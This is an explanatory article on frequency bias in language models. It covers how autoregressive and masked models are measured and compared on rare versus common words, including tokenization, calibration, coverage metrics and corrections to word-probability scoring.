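# Frequency bias in word prediction: how language models handle rare words

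## What does it mean for a language model to favour frequent words?

Frequency bias is the tendency of language models to handle common words better than rare ones. A language model is a program that assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of appearing at a given point in a text. It learns these probabilities from large collections of writing, in which a few words such as "the" and "of" appear constantly and most words hardly ever do, so it has very few examples of most words to learn from. Researchers use the term "frequency bias" in more than one sense, and whether this imbalance makes a model wrong about rare words, or only less successful with them, depends partly on which sense they mean.

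### Two ways to predict a word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains both main kinds of language model with the sentence "So long and thanks for all the fish". An autoregressive model, the kind behind GPT, Claude and Llama, works from left to right. To predict "all", it takes "So long and thanks for" as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word. "All" is a good continuation, but so are "the" and "your". To generate text, the program picks one word, adds it to the end of the input and predicts again.

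A masked language model uses the words on both sides of a gap to fill it, as in "So long and thanks for ___ the fish". The words after the gap make "the" and "your" very unlikely, so the missing word is easier to predict than it would be from the preceding words alone. BERT is the best-known model of this kind. To train it, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) randomly chose 15% of the positions in each stretch of text as prediction targets. They put a special gap marker at 80% of these positions, put a random substitute at 10%, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They mixed the three to make training a little more like later use, when the marker never appears in the input.

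Only the chosen positions count towards the training score, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as an inefficiency of BERT and its descendants. For rare words the arithmetic is stark. A word that occurs 100 times in the training text is a target about 15 times in one pass through it, whereas an autoregressive model has to predict all 100 occurrences. (BERT's training took about 40 passes, which softens the difference.)

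### Words and pieces of words

"The dog chased the cat and the cat ran" contains nine word tokens (running words) but only six word types (distinct words). Jurafsky and Martin call a running word an "instance" and keep "token" for the unit a model predicts, which is often smaller than a word and is usually called a subword token.

A language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, and no list of whole words is complete. The common solution is an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single entries, while rare words and words that never occurred in the text are split into pieces. For example, a vocabulary built from text without "lower" can still produce it as "low" plus "er". BERT's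 vocabulary, which comes from a related method, has 30,000 entries, and more recent models have up to about 200,000.

Dudy and Bedrick (2020), in *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, give an example of how splitting words into pieces affects a rare word. After "The tyrannosaurus was chased by the", a model must predict "velociraptor" one piece at a time, and the probability of the whole word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If the pieces had probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9 (invented figures), the word would have a probability of 0.009. Nearly all the difficulty would lie in predicting the first piece, since few other English words begin the way "velociraptor" does.

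A rare word is therefore different from a rare vocabulary entry. The entry "er", for example, is common but is part of many uncommon words, so a finding about rare entries may not carry over to rare words.

### From scores to loss

The last part of a model is its output layer. The rest of the network turns the context into a list of numbers, *h*, and from *h* the output layer computes a score for every vocabulary entry. This score is the entry's logit:

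zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is a list of numbers belonging to entry *i*, and bᵢ is a single number added to its score whatever the context. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that could follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.49. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of "all" lowers the combined probability of the other three words.

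Training compares these probabilities with the word that really came next. The cross-entropy loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct entry:

loss = −ln p(correct entry)

The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8, if the next word is "all", and about 2.5 if it is "that". Training gradually adjusts the model's numbers to lower the average loss over all the positions the model has to predict.

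### Zipf's law, and what an average leaves out

That average is over word occurrences, which are very unevenly spread across words. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. The Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, loosely fits this pattern, with 69,971 occurrences of "the", 36,411 of "of" and 28,852 of "and".

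Suppose the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The word of rank *r* would make up a share of running text equal to 1/*r* divided by about 11.4, the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000. This gives the following shares.

| Words, by frequency rank | Share of running text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 1–10 | 25.7% |
| 1–100 | 45.5% |
| 1–1,000 | 65.7% |
| 1–25,000 | 93.9% |
| 25,001–50,000 | 6.1% |

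The 100 most common words make up about 45% of the text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up about 6%. Real corpora come close to this, at least for the most common words. The same calculation puts the share of the 2,500 most common words at 73.7%, and *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) reports 74.4% and 75.5% in two large collections of web text.

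Kim also writes the overall loss as an average of the losses on individual vocabulary entries, weighted by each entry's share of the text. For the 50,000 words above, lowering the loss on every word in the rarer half by 1 would multiply the probability of each correct rare word by about 2.7. That would be a very large improvement for 25,000 words, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.06. An improvement of 0.065 on each word in the more common half would lower the average by the same amount, and hardly anyone would notice it in any single word. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of how well a model predicts most of the words in its vocabulary.

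Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare words. Dudy and Bedrick imagine a test text in which "the" makes up 20% of the words. A program that answered "the" every time would score 20% while getting only one word type right. They therefore measure accuracy separately for common and rare words.

Many researchers measure word frequency on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic scale on which 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each further point means ten times as many (White and Arase, 2026). The test sentences in their paper, *FreqBLiMP*, include "lauded" and "laymen" among words between 2.4 and 3.2, and "songster" among those between 1.2 and 2.2. *FreqBLiMP* uses general estimates of English usage, but a word's rarity for a particular model depends on the text that the model learned from. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of rare-word knowledge, sorts words by their count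 in a given training corpus. In its 100-million-word corpus, the verbs that occur once include "yammer", "introspect" and "bilk", while "prowling" and "decorating" occur between 16 and 32 times. An adult reader would understand all of these, and many of the words that are rare for a model are likewise ordinary words that people seldom write.

### Three claims under one name

Researchers use "frequency bias" for three different claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another.

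In the weakest sense, a language model favours frequent words if its guesses are right less often when the correct word is rare. Even a perfect model can do this, so low accuracy on rare words may only mean that those words are hard to predict. Suppose that in some context the next word is "dog" six times in ten, "cat" three times and "poodle" once. A perfect model gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its first guess is always "dog", so its accuracy on "poodle" is zero even though its probabilities are correct.

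A stronger claim is that rare words receive too little probability. A model that gave "poodle" 0.04 in that context would underestimate how often the word occurs there. Accuracy would not reveal the mistake, since the model's first guess is "dog" either way. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, uses this sense and tests whether an entry's predicted probability, averaged over contexts, equals its frequency in the data. Agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Kar's test is fairly coarse, because a model could give "poodle" too much probability in sentences about furniture and too little in sentences about dogs and still be right on average.

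The remaining claim is that models prefer a wrong sentence with common words to a right one with rare words, where "prefer" means only that they give it a higher probability. Researchers test this with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) gives the example of "Grace's piano teachers are known" and "Grace's piano teachers are replied". "Known" was between eight and nine times as frequent as "replied" in the training text, so a model could pick the right sentence just because it contains the more common word. The informative pairs have the more common word in the wrong sentence. If a model does markedly worse on those, word frequency is influencing a choice that should depend on grammar.

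This last claim does not follow from the others. White and Arase point out that rare words can make both sentences of a pair less probable without changing which one is more probable. Both might become a thousand times less probable while the grammatical one stayed twice as probable as the other. Choosing the ungrammatical sentence also does not prove that the model's probabilities are inaccurate, because real text contains errors, and an error made of everyday words could well be more frequent than a correct sentence with an obscure verb. Accuracy figures for common and rare words can therefore support only the accuracy claim. Testing whether rare words get too little probability requires comparing predicted with actual frequencies, and testing the claim about sentences requires pairs in which the ungrammatical sentence has the more frequent words.

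"Bias" also has two other meanings in this field, one of which is social bias. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with male pronouns. Social bias also comes from what is frequent in the training text, but the harm is unfair treatment of people, and the words involved ("he", "she") are among the most common in English.

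The other is the number bᵢ in the formula for the logit, called the bias parameter. It is connected with word frequency because raising bᵢ raises the probability of entry *i* in every context. Kar analyses a simplified model that has only bias parameters, and their best values are the logarithms of the entries' frequencies. In that model, a more common word should have a larger bias, and "frequency bias" in the sense of a fault would mean a departure from those values.

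### Where it matters

Text-entry aids show frequency bias most plainly. A phone keyboard saves its user little by suggesting "the", which takes only three keystrokes to type. Suggesting "velociraptor" at the right moment would save many more, but the keyboard is least likely to suggest rare words like this.

Dudy and Bedrick suggest that an over-emphasis on common words may be one source of dull and repetitive generated text. The way a program picks words from the model's probabilities also matters. According to Jurafsky and Martin, always taking the most probable word produces generic and often repetitive text. Dividing all the logits by a number below one, called the temperature, before applying softmax has a similar but milder effect. With a temperature of 0.5, "all" in the four-word example rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. The model itself has not changed, so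 bland output alone does not show that its probabilities were wrong.

Names and technical terms often convey the main point of a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin note that these words keep multiplying as a collection of text grows, while grammatical words such as "a" and "of" form a more or less fixed set. The number of distinct words rises a little faster than the square root of the total number of words, so a larger training corpus adds new rare words as well as more examples of the old ones.

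How much frequency bias should worry developers is debatable. Kim finds that the most frequent words in training text also make up about three quarters of common benchmark tests, so a model can score better on these tests while getting worse at rare words.

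## How is prediction measured for frequent and rare words separately?

Researchers can learn little about rare words from an overall score, so they sort the words of a test text into frequency bands and score each band separately. They do this by counting the model's correct guesses or by using the probability it gave to the correct word.

### Counting correct guesses

In the simplest test, a model predicts each word of a text from the words before it. Top-1 accuracy is the share of words that are the model's first guess, and top-10 accuracy is the share that are among its first ten:

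top-k accuracy = words found among the first k guesses / all word tokens in the test

Top-10 accuracy suits a phone keyboard that offers several suggestions, and it counts more predictions of rare words as correct than top-1 accuracy does. In the earlier example with "dog" and "cat", "poodle" is never a top-1 hit but always a top-10 hit. It would probably still be a top-10 hit if the model gave it a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.1, so top-10 accuracy is no better than top-1 at showing whether rare words get too little probability.

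In 2020 Dudy and Bedrick proposed two measures that take frequency into account. Stratified token coverage is accuracy within one frequency band. Type coverage is the share of distinct words that the model predicts correctly at least once. If a word type *v* occurs n(v) times in the test and the model gets h(v) of these right, then for a band of types:

token coverage = sum of h(v) over the band / sum of n(v) over the band

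type coverage = number of types in the band with h(v) ≥ 1 / number of types in the band

A hypothetical test shows how far these measures can diverge. It has 1,000 word tokens: 10 common types that occur 60 times each, 20 mid-frequency types that occur 15 times each, and 50 rare types that occur twice each. Model A predicts 300 tokens correctly, all from 5 of the common types. Model B also predicts 300 correctly, with 240 from 8 common types, 45 from 9 mid-frequency types and 15 from 15 rare types.

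| Band | Token coverage, A | Token coverage, B | Type coverage, A | Type coverage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Middling | 0% | 15% | 0% | 45% |
| Rare | 0% | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| All | 30% | 30% | 6% | 40% |

Both models are 30% accurate, but model A never predicts 75 of the 80 word types. The rare types make up only a tenth of the text, so model B's correct predictions of them add just 1.5 percentage points to its accuracy.

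Type coverage overstates B's accuracy, however, because a type counts as covered after a single correct prediction. B's 8 common types all count, even though B misses half of their occurrences. A stricter measure is the accuracy for each type, averaged over the 80 types, which is 6% for A and 18% for B.

Type coverage also depends on how often each type occurs in the test. B has the same token coverage for middling and rare words, yet its type coverage is 45% for one band and 30% for the other. A middling type has 15 chances of a hit and a rare type only two. If every occurrence had an independent chance *a* of being a hit, the expected type coverage for types with *n* occurrences would be

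1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With *a* at 0.15, this is 28% for two occurrences and 91% for fifteen. The real contrast is less extreme because hits cluster on the more predictable words, but a longer test text will still raise type coverage without any change in the model. The measure works well for comparing two models on the same test, but comparing frequency bands with it is risky unless every type has the same number of test occurrences.

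Dudy and Bedrick also tried a soft-match accuracy, which gives credit for near misses. They trained word embeddings on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each embedding is a list of 50 numbers, and words found in similar contexts have similar lists. A guess counts as a hit if it is the correct word or one of that word's *k* nearest neighbours, with *k* as high as 100. They had in mind someone choosing from a keyboard's suggestions, who might well accept a synonym.

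Soft matching can hide frequency bias. If "dog" is a neighbour of "poodle", a model that always guesses "dog" gets credit even when the correct word is "poodle". Neighbours can also be opposites, such as "increase" and "decrease", and the neighbours of a rare word are the least reliable because its embedding is learned from few examples.

### Using the probabilities

The average loss for a word type uses the probabilities themselves:

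loss(v) = −(1 / n(v)) × sum of ln p(v | context) over the occurrences of v

With this measure, the loss does rise, from 2.3 to 3.2, when the probability of "poodle" drops from 0.1 to 0.04. But even a perfect model would have a loss of 2.3 in that context, which is already high. A high loss on rare words is therefore not evidence of a fault without an estimate of how low the loss could have been.

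The usual training loss weights each type's loss by its share of the text. The token-balanced loss of Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, weights all *V* vocabulary entries equally:

token-balanced loss = (1 / V) × sum of loss(v) over all entries

In the earlier 50,000-word example, the improvement to the rarer half lowers the ordinary average by only 0.06 but the balanced average by 0.5. Pinto and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they raised weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's weights small, from 0 to 1. The average loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while the balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163.

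They measured both on the film reviews that the models had trained on. The models predicted this text with over 98% accuracy, so they had largely memorised it, and the figures are weak evidence of how well they would predict new text. Equal weighting is also less precise, because a vocabulary entry that occurs once counts as much as "the" although its loss comes from a single prediction. Neither the balanced loss nor the ordinary one can separate words that are hard to predict from words that a model predicts badly.

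The log ratio is better suited to that question. It turns Kar's calibration test into a number for each entry, with the average taken over all contexts, including those where other words came next:

r(v) = ln(average predicted probability of v / actual frequency of v)

A value of zero means that the entry's predicted probability matches its frequency. At −0.69, the entry gets half the probability its frequency warrants, and at −2.3 it gets a tenth.

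The difference between an entry's average predicted probability and its actual frequency should be zero for rare and common entries alike, at least on the training text. This follows from the output layer having a bias parameter for each entry. When the bias of *v* rises slightly, the loss at a given position changes in proportion to p(v) − 1 if *v* is the correct entry and to p(v) if it is not. Averaged over the whole text, the change is proportional to the average predicted probability of *v* minus its actual frequency. As long as the two differ, training can lower the loss by moving the bias, so they must be equal once the loss can fall no further.

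A negative ratio can therefore mean that training stopped too early, or that the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers) settles on the wrong values. To tell these apart, Kar trained the same small model with stochastic gradient descent, a basic optimiser that should have no such bias. The rarest entries still had an average ratio of −0.22. Kar attributes this to unfinished training and treats it as the limit of what the measurement can resolve.

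The ratio can mislead on a small sample of new text. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of English and a model predicts it at that rate. A test of 1,000 words usually won't contain the word, which leaves the ratio undefined. If the word does occur, its measured frequency is at least ten times too high, and the ratio is −2.3 or lower even though the prediction is correct. One remedy is to choose the rare words by their frequency in some other text and pool them all, including those that don't occur in the test.

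### Deciding which words are rare

All the banded measures depend on a count of how frequent each word is, and researchers obtain and divide these counts in different ways.

| Work | Where frequency comes from | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Dudy and Bedrick | Wikipedia articles used for a last round of training | 10–99, 100–999, and 1,000 or more occurrences |
| *LongTail-Swap* | The model's own training corpus | Powers of two, from 1 up to 512 or more, plus a band for unseen forms |
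| Pinto and colleagues | The model's own training text | Powers of three |
| Kim | Large samples of web text | The 2,500 most common words and the 20,000 rarest |
| White and Arase | wordfreq, a general list of English word frequencies | 1.2–2.2, 2.4–3.2 and 3.5–5.5 on the Zipf scale |

The best way to measure how frequent a word is for a model is to count it in the model's own training text, but that count is often unavailable, and a partial count can mislead. Dudy and Bedrick counted words in the Wikipedia articles, but their models had already been trained on other collections. A word like "yeah" is scarce in an encyclopedia and much more common in the web pages used to train GPT-2.

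An outside list has the advantage of being the same for every model, and it reflects what people read and hear. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) uses wordfreq to represent an average English speaker and a separate estimate of what a particular model had seen by a given stage of its training.

Band edges also matter because the same word can fall in different bands in different studies. The Wikipedia collection contains about 103 million words, so Dudy and Bedrick's middle band runs from about one to ten occurrences per million, or 3 to 4 on the Zipf scale. A word at 3.7 is in their middle band but in the most frequent band of White and Arase, who left gaps between their bands to keep them clearly apart. Raw counts also aren't directly comparable across corpora of different sizes. Ten occurrences per million, which *LongTail-Swap* mentions as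 a conventional upper limit for rare words, is 100 occurrences in a corpus of 10 million words and 1,000 in one of 100 million.

A wide frequency band can hide an imbalance between words, just as an overall average can. "The" and a word that occurs 1,000 times both fall into a band of "1,000 or more", and "the" will dominate that band's token coverage. Narrow bands avoid this but contain fewer test words each, so their scores are noisier.

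Researchers must also choose whether to count inflected forms or lemmas, which are dictionary headwords such as "walk" for "walks", "walked" and "walking". White and Arase count the form that appears in the sentence. *LongTail-Swap* does too, so it needs a band for forms that never occur in training. Counting forms suits measuring how well a model predicts a particular string of letters, but it can exaggerate how unfamiliar a word is. Training data that lacks "introspected" may still contain "introspect" and thousands of other verbs ending in "-ed".

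Letter case has a similar effect. The version of BERT that Dudy and Bedrick tested converts all text to lower case, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, keep capitals. The lower-case model treats "Turkey" and "turkey" as one type with their combined count, and it never has to predict a capital letter.

Letter case can noticeably affect performance. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) used BERT to choose among candidate speech transcripts without capitals or punctuation. On the harder of their two test sets, 17.0% of words were wrong with the lower-case version of BERT and 17.4% with the version that keeps capitals.

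### From subword tokens to whole words

The basic rule for scoring a split word is the product of its pieces' probabilities, each given the context and the pieces before it:

P(word) = P(piece 1) × P(piece 2 | piece 1) × P(piece 3 | pieces 1 and 2) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss of a word is the sum of the losses of its pieces. Kim adds these losses to compare models whose vocabularies split words differently.

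Averaging over the pieces instead would make rare words look easier to predict than they are. With the invented figures used earlier for "velociraptor", the three pieces have losses of 3.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The word's loss is their sum, 4.7, but the average per piece is 1.6, which is the loss of a word with a probability of about 0.2.

The same choice affects scores for whole sentences. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a set of Romanian minimal pairs, reports that one small GPT-2 model has an accuracy of 53.0% using the summed log probabilities of the two sentences, 55.1% using each sum divided by the number of words, and 64.9% using each sum divided by the number of subword tokens. Its main score also subtracts the log probability the tokens would have based on their frequencies alone. This subtraction is reasonable in a test of grammar, but it removes part of the effect that a study of frequency bias is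 meant to measure.

Accuracy also needs a rule for words split into pieces. Dudy and Bedrick built the first guess by always taking the most probable next piece, which does not always produce the most probable word. Suppose "car" has a probability of 0.3 as a first piece, shared equally among "carpenter", "carter" and "cartographer", and "nurse" has a probability of 0.2. The procedure starts with "car" and ends with a word that has a probability of 0.1, even though "nurse" is more probable.

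Top-10 accuracy counted a hit if each piece of the correct word was among the ten most probable pieces at its step. A three-piece word can therefore count as a hit without being among the ten most probable words, because ten options at each step allow up to 1,000 combinations.

A less obvious problem is identifying where words end. GPT-2 and many other models attach the space between two words to the start of the second. The entry for "mark" is therefore a space followed by "mark", and its probability also covers longer words such as "marker" and "marked". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found that many recent studies had used such probabilities as if they covered only the complete word.

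Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than one. If a model is certain that the next piece is "mat" and that "ron" follows, then "mat" and "matron" both have a probability of 1. More generally, "matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat", even after "I was a", where it clearly fits better. Instead, the word after "mat" gets a lower probability, because a word such as "in" has to compete with the very likely "ron".

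Both papers arrive at the same correction:

P(word) = product of the pieces × P(a new word starts after this word) / P(a new word starts after the context)

The numerator removes the cases in which the word would have continued. The denominator accounts for the previous word already being known to have ended. In an invented example, if the entry "mark" has a probability of 0.02 after "She saw the", a new word follows "mark" 70% of the time, and a new word follows "the" 99% of the time, the corrected probability is 0.02 × 0.7 / 0.99, or about 0.014. The model already computes all the probabilities needed, so the correction takes almost no extra computation.

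Whether a new word starts also depends on what counts as a word. Pimentel and Meister give the example of "word's", which can be one word or two, and a comma directly after a word raises the same question. According to Oh and Schuler, the correction matters most where a space is improbable, such as where a comma is expected, and for models trained on little text.

When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses, one of reading times and one of word lengths, the measured values changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions stayed the same. The uncorrected method introduces uneven error into frequency bands because it favours words spelled like the beginning of other words, whether they are common or rare.

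A model can produce the same word from different token sequences, and it gives each sequence some probability. For example, it could spell "probability" as "prob" plus "ability", or letter by letter. The exact probability of the word is the sum of the probabilities of all these sequences. Most studies use only the standard split, which slightly underestimates the probability of words that can be split in many ways.

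### Scoring words with a masked model

A masked model sees the words on both sides of a gap, so it does not directly give a probability for a whole sentence. Salazar and colleagues used a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. They make one copy of the sentence for each subword token, hide a different token in each copy, and add up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens:

PLL(sentence) = sum over all tokens of ln P(token | all the other tokens)

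The score is called "pseudo" because its terms do not combine into the probability of the sentence. In "San Francisco", each word is easy to predict from the other, so the pair gets a high score even if it is unexpected in the sentence. An autoregressive model, by contrast, has to predict "San" from only the words before it.

Dividing by the number of tokens *N* in a collection of sentences, and reversing the logarithm, gives the pseudo-perplexity:

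pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(sum of PLL over all sentences) / N)

Lower values mean better prediction. They are comparable only between models with the same subword vocabulary. To reduce this problem, Salazar and colleagues suggest counting words instead of subword tokens.

The "San Francisco" effect also occurs inside words, where it raises the scores of rare ones. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example of "souvenir", which BERT's vocabulary splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so the word gets a high score even where the context makes it surprising. Frequent words are mostly single vocabulary entries and don't get this increase, so the original method can hide a frequency bias in a masked model.

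Their correction hides the piece being predicted and the later pieces of the same word. They compared it with a version that hides the whole word for each prediction.

| Method | Pieces visible when predicting "uven" | Effect on split words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "so" and "ir" | Scores too high |
| Left to right within the word | "so" | Closest to expected behaviour |
| Whole word hidden | None | Scores too low |

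In an invented example, the original method gives the three pieces probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, for a product of 0.85. In the left-to-right method, the model predicts "so" from the rest of the sentence alone, perhaps with a probability of 0.002. If the remaining pieces then get 0.6 and 0.99, the product is about 0.001. This product is an ordinary whole-word probability, in which each piece's probability depends on the pieces before it. Hiding the whole word for every prediction is too severe because the model must predict "uven" without knowing that the word begins with "so".

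Kauf and Ivanova tested the methods on short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir", in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words. Longer sentences should be less probable on average, but the original method scored them higher. Both alternatives corrected this. Kauf and Ivanova also scored single words in the neutral context "My word is" and compared the scores with word counts from Google's digitised books. The original method greatly overestimated the probability of rare words, and the left-to-right method's scores matched word frequency best.

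Agreement with frequency is a sensible check in a neutral context, where a more common word is more likely, but it does not prove that the probabilities are the right size. The choice of method made less difference on minimal pairs, where both sentences often contain the same split words. The left-to-right method raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7% and BERT's from 84.2% to 84.7%.

With the corrected score, the input still shows how many pieces the missing word has. Three gap markers in a row mean three pieces, which rules out nearly all common words and leaves more probability for the rare ones. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge that fixing the number of pieces limits the possible alternatives.

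*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a masked model that avoids this. It replaces the whole word with a single marker and adds up the probabilities of every way of splitting that word into pieces. The method requires a model trained for this purpose, so it cannot be used to rescore existing BERT or RoBERTa models.

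## How large is the gap in BERT-style and GPT-style models?

Dudy and Bedrick made the most direct comparison of the two families, testing two autoregressive models, GPT and GPT-2, and two masked models, BERT and RoBERTa. All four did worse on rare words. For example, GPT-2's first guess was right at least once for about 50% of the common words in the test and about 7% of the rare ones. It is harder to tell whether one family does worse than the other, because the four models also differ in their training text, vocabularies and treatment of capital letters.

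### Four models on the same Wikipedia articles

Dudy and Bedrick started from the published versions of the models. To make them more comparable, they fine-tuned each one (trained it further) with a single pass through the 28,475 Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. They then tested the models on 60 other articles, split into sentences. Each model had to predict every word of a sentence after the first, using only the preceding words. BERT and RoBERTa normally fill gaps in the middle of a text, so Dudy and Bedrick put a gap marker after the last known word and used the model's prediction for it.

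| Model | Family | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Type coverage, first guess | Type coverage, ten guesses | Perplexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoregressive | 35.6% | 67.8% | 26.6% | 47.3% | 34.8 |
| GPT | Autoregressive | 29.4% | 60.9% | 16.0% | 30.8% | 37.9 |
| RoBERTa | Masked | 28.2% | 59.6% | 24.7% | 42.6% | 42.2 |
| BERT | Masked | 22.1% | 51.0% | 15.6% | 29.6% | 50.7 |

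Both autoregressive models have lower, and therefore better, perplexity scores than both masked models, where the score reflects the probability of the correct word. RoBERTa is only 1.2 percentage points less accurate than GPT, but its correct guesses cover about 55% more word types. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each cover about a quarter of the types in the test, while GPT and BERT each cover about a sixth.

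GPT-2 covered about 50% of the types that occurred at least 1,000 times in the training articles, 14% of those that occurred 100 to 999 times, and 7% of those that occurred 10 to 99 times. RoBERTa covered more types than GPT in every frequency band.

GPT-2 covered about twice as many rare types as RoBERTa, and GPT covered almost twice as many as BERT, even though overall coverage was similar within each pair. The difference hardly affected accuracy because rare words make up so little of the text. BERT's shortfall against GPT came mostly from common words, where its token coverage was 8 points lower.

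Dudy and Bedrick also ran a small paraphrase test, which checked, for example, whether BERT rated a sentence about a "dog" as closer to the same sentence with "poodle" than to the one with "cat". BERT was right for 14 of 50 rare words like "poodle" and 40 of 50 common ones. Guessing would get about 25 right in each group.

Part of the drop in GPT-2's coverage from 50% to 7% comes from how coverage is measured. The test articles contain about 245,000 words, or one for every 420 in the training articles. A word with 5,000 training occurrences should therefore appear about 12 times in the test, while most words with 50 won't appear. A model with the same 7% chance of predicting any occurrence of any word would cover 7% of the types that occur once in the test and, by the formula given earlier, 58% of those that occur 12 times.

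GPT-2 is still less accurate on rare types than on the text as a whole. A model's accuracy on a type can be above zero only if the model covers that type, so GPT-2's accuracy on rare types, averaged over types, is at most about 7%, compared with 35.6% on the whole text.

This test gave the models one sentence at a time, which probably makes names look harder to predict than they are in practice. A surname that is rare in English may appear dozens of times in an article about someone with that name, and a model given the whole article can use earlier mentions to predict the name.

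### Other differences between the four models

GPT and BERT, the two models with low type coverage, are also the two that convert all text to lower case. Dudy and Bedrick do not say how they handled this in scoring. If the test words kept their capitals, GPT and BERT could never have matched "Napoleon", and names make up much of an encyclopedia's rare vocabulary. If the test words were lower case for these two models, their percentages are based on a different list of types from the one used for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, one that counts "Turkey" and "turkey" as the same type.

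The effect could be large. Suppose that capitals did count and that RoBERTa did equally well on types with and without them. If about 35% of all types had a capital, GPT's coverage of 16.0% of all types would be 24.7% of the types it could spell, which would match RoBERTa. A 35% share of capitalized types is high but not absurd for Wikipedia. The same rule would also have lowered GPT's accuracy, so its near tie with RoBERTa might be a result of the scoring too.

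GPT-2 and RoBERTa also differ from BERT and GPT in vocabulary and training text. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same list of about 50,000 subword tokens, while BERT and GPT each have a smaller list. GPT was trained on a collection of books, and BERT on those books plus Wikipedia, totaling about 16 gigabytes. GPT-2 was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web pages, and RoBERTa on about 160 gigabytes of mixed text. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-2 and RoBERTa cover more types. Dudy and Bedrick mention model size as another possibility, but all four models have between about 110 and 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so size is unlikely to matter much.

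The scoring of split words may add a smaller distortion. Dudy and Bedrick's published procedure counts a prediction as correct as soon as its pieces spell the target word, so a model that would have gone on to produce "marker" gets credit for "mark". How often this happens depends on how a model's vocabulary divides words, so it may help some of the four models more than others.

The masked models had a more obvious handicap, since the test left out the words after the gap. Putting the gap marker last probably made their predictions worse too. The last position in ordinary text is usually a punctuation mark, and each gap marker stands for one vocabulary entry, so a model trained on such text will tend to predict a full stop or a whole common word there, and seldom the first piece of a rare word. Fine-tuning should partly correct this, but a single pass through WikiText-103 is very little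 compared with BERT's original training on 3.3 billion words.

The masked models may have had an advantage because BERT and RoBERTa were originally trained on Wikipedia, quite possibly including the test articles, while GPT-2's developers had removed Wikipedia from its training text. The twofold difference in the rare band applies to masked models used as left-to-right predictors. It is weak evidence of how well they fill a gap in the middle of a sentence.

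### What could separate the families in principle

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, set out the losses for the two kinds of training. In words, they are:

autoregressive loss = −sum over all positions of ln p(token | the tokens before it)

masked loss = −sum over the hidden positions of ln p(token | the visible tokens)

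The formulas differ in which tokens the model can use as context, how many positions count toward the loss, and how the model treats several missing tokens at once. Each difference could affect how the model predicts rare words.

#### Context on both sides

Seeing the words that follow a missing word makes it much easier to predict. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained a GPT-2-type and a BERT-type model of nearly equal size on the same text with the same vocabulary. The perplexity on new text was 30.2 for GPT-2 and 7.2 for BERT, which also sees the later words. These perplexities are roughly equivalent to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens for GPT-2 and 7 for BERT.

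Rare words should gain the most from extra context, even in a perfect model. Without context, the best estimate of a word's probability is its overall frequency. For the probability to reach 0.1, context must raise it tenfold for a word that makes up 1% of all text, but 100,000-fold for a word that occurs once per million words.

Evidence for this comes from masked diffusion models, a newer kind of masked model. They are trained to fill in texts that have anything from a small part to all of their content hidden, and they write by starting from a row of gaps and filling them in over many steps. In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, on about a million worked answers to reasoning problems. They hid between about 25% and 84% of the tokens in each answer and recorded the probability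 the model gave the correct token, for about half a billion tokens in total.

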